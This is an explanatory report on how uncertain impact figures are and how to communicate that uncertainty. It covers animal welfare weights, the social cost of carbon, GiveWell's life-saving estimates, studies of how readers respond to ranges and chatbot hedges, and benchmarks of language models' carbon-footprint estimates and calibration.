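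Those ranges still assume that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Rethink Priorities thinks dropping hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not much more. Someone who thinks human suffering matters more simply because it is human would discount the figures further, and research on chickens could not determine by how much.

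Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that a species may score low only because few people have studied it, and that the researchers recorded traits as present or absent even when they come in degrees. The researchers also had to choose which traits to include and how much weight to give each model. Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of these limitations but replied that fixing them would move the figures in different directions, since better data would probably raise those for fish and finer scoring would lower some others. He says he has never taken the precise numbers very seriously, but thinks people should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

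The estimates are therefore weak evidence that bees feel more than salmon, a result Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. They are better evidence against giving chickens no weight, because that requires being nearly certain either that chickens feel nothing or that their feelings don't count.

### What does a tonne of CO2 cost?

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the present and future damage from one extra tonne of CO2. Governments can compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. A rule that cuts emissions at 100 dollars a tonne has benefits greater than its cost if the damage is valued at 185 dollars a tonne, but not if it is valued at 51.

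Economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, once with the extra tonne and once without it. They then convert each year's difference in damage to its value today and add up the results:

social cost of carbon = sum, over all future years, of (extra damage in that year ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years from now))

SCC = Σ ΔD(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here ΔD(t) is the extra damage t years from now and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year of delay. For 100 dollars of damage in 100 years:

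- at 2%, the value today is 100 ÷ 1.02^100 = 13.80 dollars
- at 5%, it is 100 ÷ 1.05^100 = 0.76 dollars

The climate damage is the same in both lines, but it counts 18 times as much at the lower rate.

Economists often build the discount rate from three parts: r = δ + ηg. The growth rate of consumption, g, is a forecast. Pure time preference, δ, is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because they live later, and η describes how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Suppose two economists agree on the facts, including a forecast of 2% growth, but make different moral judgements. The first thinks future people count fully (δ = 0) and sets η at 1, which gives a rate of 2%. The second chooses δ = 1% and η = 2, which gives 5%.

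Some economists prefer to take the discount rate from financial markets, because a government could invest the money it doesn't spend on the climate and leave later generations richer. Market rates can be observed, but they come from trades among people alive now, in which people born in 2100 have no part.

Official estimates have changed with these choices. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* gives the values used by past US administrations as 42 to 190 dollars a ton. The 190 figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 report, at a 2% discount rate for emissions in 2020. The same report gives 120 dollars at 2.5% and 340 dollars at 1.5%.

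Academic estimates go higher. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) puts the cost above 1,200 dollars a ton, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026. In a discussion of the paper, Lazarus (2024) compared an early version's estimate of 1,056 dollars with 51 from the US government's interagency group and 185 from an influential 2022 assessment by Rennert and colleagues. Another version of the paper gives 1,367.

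The jump to 1,200 is mostly a factual disagreement. Earlier studies compared countries' own temperatures with their output, and Bilal and Känzig write that these studies imply a loss of 1 to 3% of world output for each degree of warming. They used global temperature instead, which tracks extreme weather more closely, and found a loss of 12% in the version that gives 1,367 dollars. More years of data should help show which estimate is right. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, say the approach challenges the conventional way of estimating climate risk.

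Other researchers have added kinds of damage that earlier models left out. Kerlin's *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity* (2026) reports a University of California study that puts lost work from heat stress at 41 dollars for each ton emitted in 2025. Nordqvist's *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (2026) explains that this is a modelled present value, so it too depends on discounting. Italian Network's *IMPATTO SU OCEANI FINO A IERI SOTTOSTIMATO* (2026) describes a study in which damage to the oceans adds 48 dollars and nearly doubles the total. The starting figure must have been around 50 dollars, and the same 48 would raise an estimate of 185 by only about a quarter. Adding 41 and 48 to Bilal and Känzig's figure could count some damage twice, because they estimated losses to the whole economy.

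The US federal government has largely stopped using the social cost of carbon. The Trump administration told agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law requires it, according to The Daily Climate. In February 2026 the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and estimated savings of more than $1.3 trillion. It didn't estimate the costs to health and the environment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). Leaving out a cost has the same effect on the total as setting it at zero, a far more extreme choice than a 5% discount rate. Some states still use the social cost of carbon. The new energy plan from Virginia's governor refers to it, according to Pope (2026), *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

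### What does it cost to save a life?

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, estimates that saving a life through its top charities costs several thousand dollars. For mosquito nets, its analysts start with the cost of a net and the number of children it protects. They multiply the number of children by the local death rate from malaria and by the reduction in deaths found in randomised trials, then adjust for differences between the trials and the current programme. These are all factual estimates, though uncertain.

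GiveWell uses moral weights to compare nets with a programme that does something else, such as raising incomes. It gives one unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year. In the weights it adopted in 2020, preventing a young child's death from malaria was worth well over 100 units. GiveWell based those weights mostly on a survey of its donors, and less on the views of its staff and of people living in poverty in Kenya and Ghana.

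Suppose that a million dollars spent on mosquito nets prevents 200 deaths, and that the same money spent on an income programme doubles consumption for 16,000 people for a year. If doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit, the income programme is worth 16,000 units. The nets are worth 24,000 units if preventing a death is worth 120, but only 10,000 if it is worth 50. The two programmes are equal at 80. A larger trial of nets could change the estimate of 200 deaths, but it couldn't help a donor decide whether the right weight is above or below 80.

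GiveWell warns readers not to take its cost-effectiveness figures literally. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave a statistical reason in a 2011 blog post, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. An unusually high estimate is more likely than a typical one to contain an error in the charity's favour, so one should adjust it towards the average for charities, and adjust it more the less certain it is. Suppose a rough calculation rates a charity ten times as good as average. If the calculation's standard error equals the standard deviation among charities, the best guess is halfway between, at 5.5 times the average. If the standard error is three times as large, the calculation gets only a tenth of the weight and the best guess is 1.9 times. This adjustment corrects for factual errors, but it doesn't address a donor's disagreement with the weight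 given to a child's life.

### Should analysts average over moral views?

A one in ten chance that an insect is sentient is a probability about the world. Better research could move it towards zero or one, and two people with the same evidence should roughly agree on it. How much a sentient insect's death matters compared with a mouse's is a value judgement, and two people could know everything about insects and still disagree about it. Fischer and Lamey's figure of 20,000 depends on both, because they multiply by the one in ten chance and then count each insect as one death.

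Averaging over facts is usually harmless. If half of all fields lose 10 mice and half lose 20, a farmer with many fields will lose about 15 mice per field. But if each field also loses 20,000 insects, someone evenly split on whether to count insects would average 15 and 20,015 to get 10,015. Adding more fields doesn't bring the count per field closer to that average, because it is still 15 without insects and 20,015 with them.

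Still, there is a good argument for averaging over moral views. People have to choose what to eat and which programmes to fund even when they are unsure which view is right. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that chickens matter a great deal would be reckless to ignore it, much as a homeowner would be to ignore a 20% chance of fire. Averaging takes account of both how plausible each view is and how much is at stake if it is true.

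Different moral views don't share a common unit, so the view that produces the largest numbers tends to dominate the result. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that under the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' figures, effects on microorganisms would outweigh effects on humans and farmed animals. It also reports that Fischer doesn't think the method applies to such simple organisms. Someone has to decide which organisms the method covers, and that decision can affect the result more than all the data about pigs.

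Averaging also requires a choice about what to average. An analyst evenly split between discount rates of 2% and 5% could average the rates to get 3.5%, at which the present value of the 100 dollars of damage is 3.21 dollars. Averaging the present values at 2% and 5% gives 7.28 dollars, more than twice as much.

It is better to publish the results separately, since readers have different values and can't recover the separate results from an average. Fischer and Lamey make a similar point about crop deaths, saying that anyone who uses an estimate in an argument has to make sure the other side accepts its moral assumptions. Separate results also show when the choice of values doesn't change the conclusion, as with bread and chicken. Averaging makes more sense for the person or government that has to decide, because they can use their own weights and take responsibility for them. A regulator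 can publish the benefits of a rule at both 2% and 5%, but if the rule passes at one rate and fails at the other, the regulator still has to choose.

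## How do people read single numbers, ranges and hedges?

Publishing a range or several results helps only if readers notice the uncertainty and can use it. Scientists and journalists worry that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. Psychologists have tested both issues, at first mostly with news texts and forecasts and more recently with chatbots' answers.

### Does a range reduce trust?

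*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on whether admitting doubt reduces trust. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 in the first group, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement. The 0.21 drop with the range could be due to chance, but the 1.01 drop with the statement almost certainly isn't.

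Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, a random reader of the plain number would trust it more than a random reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a random reader of the sentence about 65% of the time. If there were no effect, both figures would be 50%. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

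The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted it about as much.

Format affected trust even when the information was the same. In the third experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no clear effect on trust, although the top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. Giving the range without the central figure lowered trust by about half a point, and so did writing "116,000 (±99,000)". The ± sign did not clearly lower trust in the fourth experiment, on migration, so its effect in the third may not be reliable.

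The words "estimated" and "around" didn't make people see a number as any less certain, so writing "about 4 kg" for a burger would probably convey little doubt.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to beef and chatbots because it dealt with migration, a contested subject in Britain. People with negative views of immigration trusted the official figure less, but a range or a statement of doubt affected them no differently from anyone else.

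Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a sentence saying that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. The sentence also lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points, but the range did not. Kerr and colleagues cite one study with a different result, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

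### Do readers notice how wide a range is?

A range might do little to reduce trust simply because readers pay little attention to it. Kerr and colleagues ran a second study with 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom read a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 made no difference to how uncertain people considered the forecast (3.94 with the range and 3.99 without it). The sentence about uncertainty raised the rating to 4.44.

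In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the unemployment range, with no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Even the doubled range was only about 10% either side of the figure, and most people have no idea whether that is a lot for unemployment statistics. Someone reading about grams of CO2e per megajoule probably has the same problem. A range of 50 to 120 might mean little to them until they learn that the figure for petrol is 92.

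All of these studies used uncertainty that statisticians had already expressed as one range around one figure. The participants didn't have to compare figures from analysts who had counted different things, which is the usual problem with impact estimates.

### Do people make better decisions?

People should trust a shaky number less, so measuring trust isn't enough. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) also tested decisions, in an experiment that *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes. Participants saw forecasts of the overnight low temperature and chose whether to spend money from a virtual budget on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they lost money. People who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only the temperature.

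The probability helps people decide whether to salt a road. Suppose salting costs 1,000 dollars and an unsalted icy road costs 6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. If the forecast low is 34°F with a 30% chance of freezing, not salting costs an average of 1,800 dollars a night. Someone who saw only the low, two degrees above freezing, would probably decide not to salt.

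Joslyn and LeClerc's finding that trust rose seems to conflict with the results of Kerr and colleagues, who never found that uncertainty increased trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggest a possible explanation in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*. A forecast may seem more correct when the actual weather falls within the predicted range. If the low is 31°F, a forecast of 34°F looks wrong, but a forecast of 30 to 38°F does not. Nobody gets such feedback on a burger's footprint, so the gain in trust may not carry over to footprint figures.

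There is much less evidence on decisions that depend on uncertain facts about the present. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found scattered results and no systematic research. It cites an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which students imagined booking a holiday. Those who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and some would pay a small sum to put off the decision. A diner who hears that beef's footprint is uncertain might put off changing their diet, even if every estimate in the range is higher than the one for beans.

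### What do people understand by "likely"?

Readers differ over what words such as "likely" mean. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. Fordham University describes a study in which the psychologist David Budescu asked 223 volunteers to interpret 13 IPCC sentences containing such terms. They usually read the terms as less extreme than the scientists had intended.

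Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were too close to 50%, so they were too low for what the IPCC called likely and too high for what it called unlikely. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought the estimates closer to the official definitions. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some people may be unable to suppress their own views about how probable an event is.

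In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended using words and numbers together, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. When the data allow it, authors could also give a narrower range than the default, such as "Likely (65%–75%)" instead of 60% to 85%.

People disagree more about the meaning of "possible" than about any other common probability term, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Some place it near zero and others near 50%. If an assistant calls a large land-use effect "possible", one reader could therefore think it can be ignored while another thinks it is as likely as not.

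Assistants add a further problem, because the model may attach a different probability to a hedging word than readers do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares language models with human data from psychology and finds that the probabilities differ substantially. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work that found the models broadly similar to people, although the models' readings shifted with their prior assumptions about the statement. Both results can hold if models rank the words much as people do but attach different percentages to them.

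### One vague expert or two who disagree?

An assistant could tell a driver that one analysis puts corn ethanol's footprint at 51 g CO2e per megajoule and another at 116 g, or that the footprint is between 51 and 116 g. Both versions use the same numbers, but people may react to them differently.

In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even when both pairs conveyed the same information. People also considered the conflicting sources less credible. Later studies by Cabantous and others found that people make more pessimistic best estimates when sources conflict than when the sources are imprecise. One suggested reason is that people feel they have to pick one of the two figures, and the more pessimistic one seems prudent.

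The strength of this aversion depends on the comparison. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe an experiment in which people chose between a certain 5 dollars and a gamble on a larger prize. The chance of winning was given as either a range, such as 25% to 75%, or two conflicting estimates of 25% and 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports the results of similar choices. People treated the range and the conflicting estimates alike when they compared each gamble with a certain sum, but they overwhelmingly avoided the gamble with conflicting estimates when they had to choose between the two.

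A person who asks an assistant one question sees one wording rather than two side by side, so the strong aversion to conflict may not appear. Impact estimates are also mostly about harm, and Smithson found that when the outcome was negative, people were almost evenly split between preferring conflict and preferring vagueness. Both points suggest that "studies disagree" would do less damage to an answer about beef than the general result implies.

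Baillon et al. (2012) found that people combining conflicting sources give extra weight to those that express certainty. If an assistant quotes an advocacy group's exact figure next to a research team's cautious range, the group's figure may influence readers more than its evidence justifies.

In these experiments, the sources disagree about one fact, such as the chance of winning a prize. Ethanol analysts disagree partly about what farmers do when corn prices rise. A driver who learns this has an explanation for the conflicting figures, which Smithson's participants apparently lacked. Reporting only a range makes the sources seem less at odds, but it also leaves out why they disagree.

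### What happens when an assistant says it isn't sure?

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For two of those groups, half of the answers included a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could click on links or search the web.

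| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, which is awkward for companies. Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy, and these could be due to chance. But the two hedged groups didn't differ clearly on either measure. When Kim and colleagues compared answers within a group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect, cutting agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The evidence for choosing first-person hedges over impersonal ones is therefore fairly weak.

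The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, because some of them rejected a good answer. When it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If *p* is the share of hedged answers that are right:

change in accuracy = 8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. Both limits come from rough estimates, but an assistant that hedged when it was nearly always right would probably make its users less accurate.

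Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every rate the paper lists is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore reflect only four judgements, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to come from so few.

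### Longer answers are more convincing

Most answers contain no hedge, so people have to judge them by other signs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. (How far that confidence can be trusted for impact estimates is a separate question.)

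The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

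In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People believed answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

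These explanations mostly argued for an answer, so we can't tell from them whether a paragraph on system boundaries would make a carbon footprint figure more or less convincing. But an assistant's designers shouldn't assume that a longer explanation makes readers more careful.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the model's answers much better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Kim and colleagues did find that participants' own answers improved, even though the hedges in their study were unrelated to whether the AI was right. This may be partly because their participants could look things up. Participants in the Steyvers study had only their own knowledge and the model's answer, so those who recognised a doubtful answer had little to replace it with.

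Just having an AI assistant may make people less willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence by 46 points on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points. When something was at stake, confidence rose less, by about 36 points, but accuracy fell nearly as much as it did without stakes.

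### Numbers from chatbots

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a chatbot gives people a range for a quantity such as a carbon footprint. The closest studies attach a percentage to the chatbot's reliability or to its answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two formats didn't change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also checked less themselves, apparently relying on the scores instead.

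None of the formats reliably improved accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges did. Villavicencio and colleagues point to the difficulty of the questions as an explanation. They also used groups about half the size of Kim and colleagues', so they could have missed a modest improvement.

Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video of an emergency worker consulting a chatbot. Some were told beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable, and some of those also saw its answers colour-coded by certainty. Neither kind of information significantly changed trust. However, only about half of the people who got the percentage alone remembered being told anything about reliability. People who got no information guessed on average that the chatbot was 68 to 69% reliable, so the 75% figure was close to what people already assumed.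 Few people have such a guess about a burger's footprint, so a range for it could affect them more.

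## How accurate are assistants' estimates, and do they know when they are unsure?

A range helps a reader only if the assistant's estimate is roughly right and the range is wide enough to contain the true value. Leading models now estimate many products' footprints to within a factor of two. But in recent tests, the true value fell outside their ranges far more often than it should have at the stated confidence level.

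### A right total from wrong parts

In *PCFBench* (2026), Krishna Rao and colleagues at Watershed, the carbon-accounting company, tested eight leading models from four developers on 614 expert-labelled items across six tasks. The test came out in August, so it doesn't cover models released in the autumn. When the models estimated a product's total directly, the best came within a factor of two of the declared footprint for 77% of products. According to Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*, there were 175 products, from sectors including materials, chemicals and textiles.

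A factor of two is a generous margin, since any answer from 5 to 20 kg counts as a success for a product with a declared footprint of 10 kg CO2e. If two estimates can each be wrong by that much, they are certain to be in the right order only when the true footprints differ more than fourfold. Such estimates can reliably rank beef against peas, but not chicken against eggs.

The models did worse when they had to work as an analyst would, by splitting the product into parts, finding the weight of each and matching it to an emission factor. Only 37 to 58% of the totals came within a factor of two, depending on the model. The weights of the parts were consistent with the weight of the product, as conservation of mass requires, in only 45 to 75% of the results.

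A total can be right even when its parts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an office chair is made of aluminium, with a footprint of 10 kg CO2e per kilogram, and plastic, with a footprint of 3 kg CO2e per kilogram.

| Material | True weight (kg) | True emissions (kg CO2e) | Model's weight (kg) | Model's emissions (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 4 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
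| Plastic | 6 | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 10 | 58 | 14 | 56 |

The model's total is only 3% too low, although it has halved the aluminium and doubled the plastic. This might not matter to somebody buying a chair, but a manufacturer who trusted the breakdown would try to use less plastic, when most of the emissions come from the aluminium. Adding up the weights of the parts reveals the error, because they come to 14 kg and the chair weighs 10 kg.

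Models may estimate totals more accurately than parts because manufacturers publish totals for many similar products but rarely publish the parts. If so, an assistant asked to show its working may produce a calculation that is less accurate than its first answer and had little to do with it. Rao and colleagues work for Watershed, which sells a footprinting tool and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose models perform poorly, but they designed the test for specialist tools too, including Watershed's.

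Systems built for the job can do much better. Zhang and Iyer (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents automate life-cycle assessment*, describe two AI agents they developed with colleagues to assess electronic devices. One agent breaks the device into components, the other searches public sources for their weights and sizes, and the system then looks up emission factors in a database. The results were within 19% of experts' estimates. Zhang and Iyer note that differences in method alone can shift an expert's estimate by 20% or more, so a closer match would mean little.

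Estimates have improved quickly since *AutoPCF* (2023), in which a system using GPT-3.5 gave footprints that were probably too high for most of about 20 industrial products, with a particularly large error for alumina. But AI systems still don't give reliable error bars. In *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (2025), also from Watershed, Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues wrote that statistical methods for analysing uncertainty were not yet practical for systems that calculate footprints in bulk.

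### Better at the order than at the amount

*Eco-Amazon* (Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 159 products that people buy online and that have official footprints. The models estimated each footprint from the product description. On average, o3-mini was wrong by 8 kg CO2e for clothing, 48 kg for electronics and 103 kg for home and kitchen goods.

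The models ranked the products better than they estimated the amounts. Spillo and colleagues measured the rankings with a rank correlation, which normally runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order). They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which makes the results look higher. On the usual scale, o3-mini scored about 0.93 for electronics, 0.84 for home goods and 0.51 for clothing. Gemini made larger errors in its estimates than o3-mini in all three categories but ranked the products at least as well.

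A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee the right answer for two products that a shopper is likely to compare. These are some of the examples that Spillo and colleagues list, in kilograms of CO2e:

| Product | Official | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logitech wireless mouse | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Long-sleeved T-shirt | 4.51 | 6.60 | 6.05 |
| T-shirt | 5.70 | 5.32 | 5.55 |
| 501 jeans | 33.40 | 33.40 | 33.00 |
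| ThinkPad P1 laptop | 312 | 347.50 | 639.25 |
| Dell U2717D monitor | 541 | 232.50 | 239.32 |

Both models correctly put a mouse far below a laptop, which is easy because the official figures differ nearly 80-fold. But both also put the long-sleeved shirt above the other T-shirt and the laptop above the monitor, the reverse of the official order in each case.

For the jeans, o3-mini matched the official figure to the last decimal, so it had probably seen that figure in training. Spillo and colleagues accept that this may have happened and argue that it makes the estimates more reliable. That is fair for products with an official footprint, but most products in an online shop have none, and the test probably overstates how well the models would do on those.

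### What practitioners thought of the answers

Many questions about footprints have no official figure to check against. Donaldson and colleagues therefore asked 17 experienced LCA practitioners to judge answers from 11 general-purpose models on 22 tasks, without telling them which model had written which answer. The practitioners found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the answers, but still tended to rate the answers' accuracy and explanation as average or good. Open models often did as well as commercial ones.

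The researchers chose the open models in March 2025, so newer ones may well do better. They collected only 168 reviews, which is fewer than one per answer if all 11 models answered all 22 tasks, so there were few second opinions in a field where experts often disagree. Donaldson and colleagues report that some models invented up to 40% of their citations, but the formula they print for this rate counts the correct citations instead of the invented ones, so the 40% figure is somewhat uncertain.

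### How often does the range contain the answer?

Researchers can measure coverage, the share of a model's stated ranges that contain the true answer, by asking the model many questions with known answers. In three recent tests, coverage fell well short of the stated confidence level.

| Test | Published | Questions | Models | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QuantSightBench* | April 2026 | 1,000 forecasts, with a news search | 11, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 90% | 61.5 to 79.1% |
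| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | April 2026 | 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs | 11, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 95% | 9 to 44% |
| *LLMs are Overconfident* | October 2025 | 500 rough estimates | Small models such as GPT-4o mini | 99% | About 65% on average |

None of them includes the leading models of autumn 2026, and there seems to be no published test of those models' ranges.

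*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of that year's silver shortage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often, 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. All of the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width of a range partly reflected how hard the question was, but they didn't widen the ranges enough.

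Coverage also varied with the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. This could matter for impact estimates because carbon footprints can range from grams to billions of tonnes.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate statistics that the researchers had calculated from large datasets, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Nobody had published the answers in that form, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave ranges that contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models were also more accurate. Half of Opus's estimates were within about 23% of the true value, while Haiku's typical error was about 90%.

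*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give only the power of ten, which is 13 for the pennies. Asking for more confidence barely changed how often their ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

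The results of a fourth test were more mixed. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, to estimate 178 statistics on health, company finance and jobs, giving a probability distribution for each rather than a single range. The models were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about jobs. On company finance, even the best models' ranges had to extend three standard deviations either side of their estimates to cover 80% of the true values. For a well-calibrated bell curve, about 1.3 would be enough.

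Renda and colleagues also compared models' guesses with averages from small random samples of the people, companies or job adverts in question. On health, o4-mini's guess was closer to the truth than an average of five people 74% of the time, but closer than an average of 30 people only 38% of the time. Combining the guess with five real data points was more accurate than using the data alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. A model's estimate can therefore be a useful starting point even when a handful of measurements would be about as accurate.

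### Why coverage varies from 9% to 79%

The models account for part of the difference, since the 9% comes from a small model and the 79% from one of the best of early 2026. The questions account for more. Hobor and colleagues measured coverage of about 20% for GPT-5.2, while Qin and Andriushchenko measured 74.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, with a lower target and a news search.

Models look more overconfident on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on some of the easy ones. Anyone who answered every question with "about 85%" confidence would show a similar pattern, because that figure is too high for hard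 questions and too low for easy ones.

In one of the sets, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, knowing only the person's sex and current age. They also stated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. Their average confidence of being within one year was 34.2%, but the real probability, based on life tables, was 9.6%. Hobor and colleagues' questions were hard in a similar way, because a model may know a lot about German personality surveys without knowing the exact share of people above a particular cut-off.

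The wording of the question may matter too. One of Hobor and colleagues' sample questions asks for a "95% confidence interval". Statisticians usually use that term in surveys for the error from questioning a sample instead of the whole population. If 40% of 500 people say yes, the interval is about 36 to 44%. A model that took the question this way would give a narrow range even if it had little idea of the survey's result. Renda and colleagues told their models more explicitly to express uncertainty about the true value for the whole group. Their models were underconfident on jobs data, which both teams used.

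An assistant could make the same mistake with beef. Someone who asks for a range might get the sampling error from one study, the spread between farms or the spread between methods, and these ranges can differ several-fold. GPT-5.1 handled a similar ambiguity well in an example from Qin and Andriushchenko. When asked to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it gave 4.52 to 4.96 million, specified that this was for the metropolitan area, and offered a separate forecast for the city.

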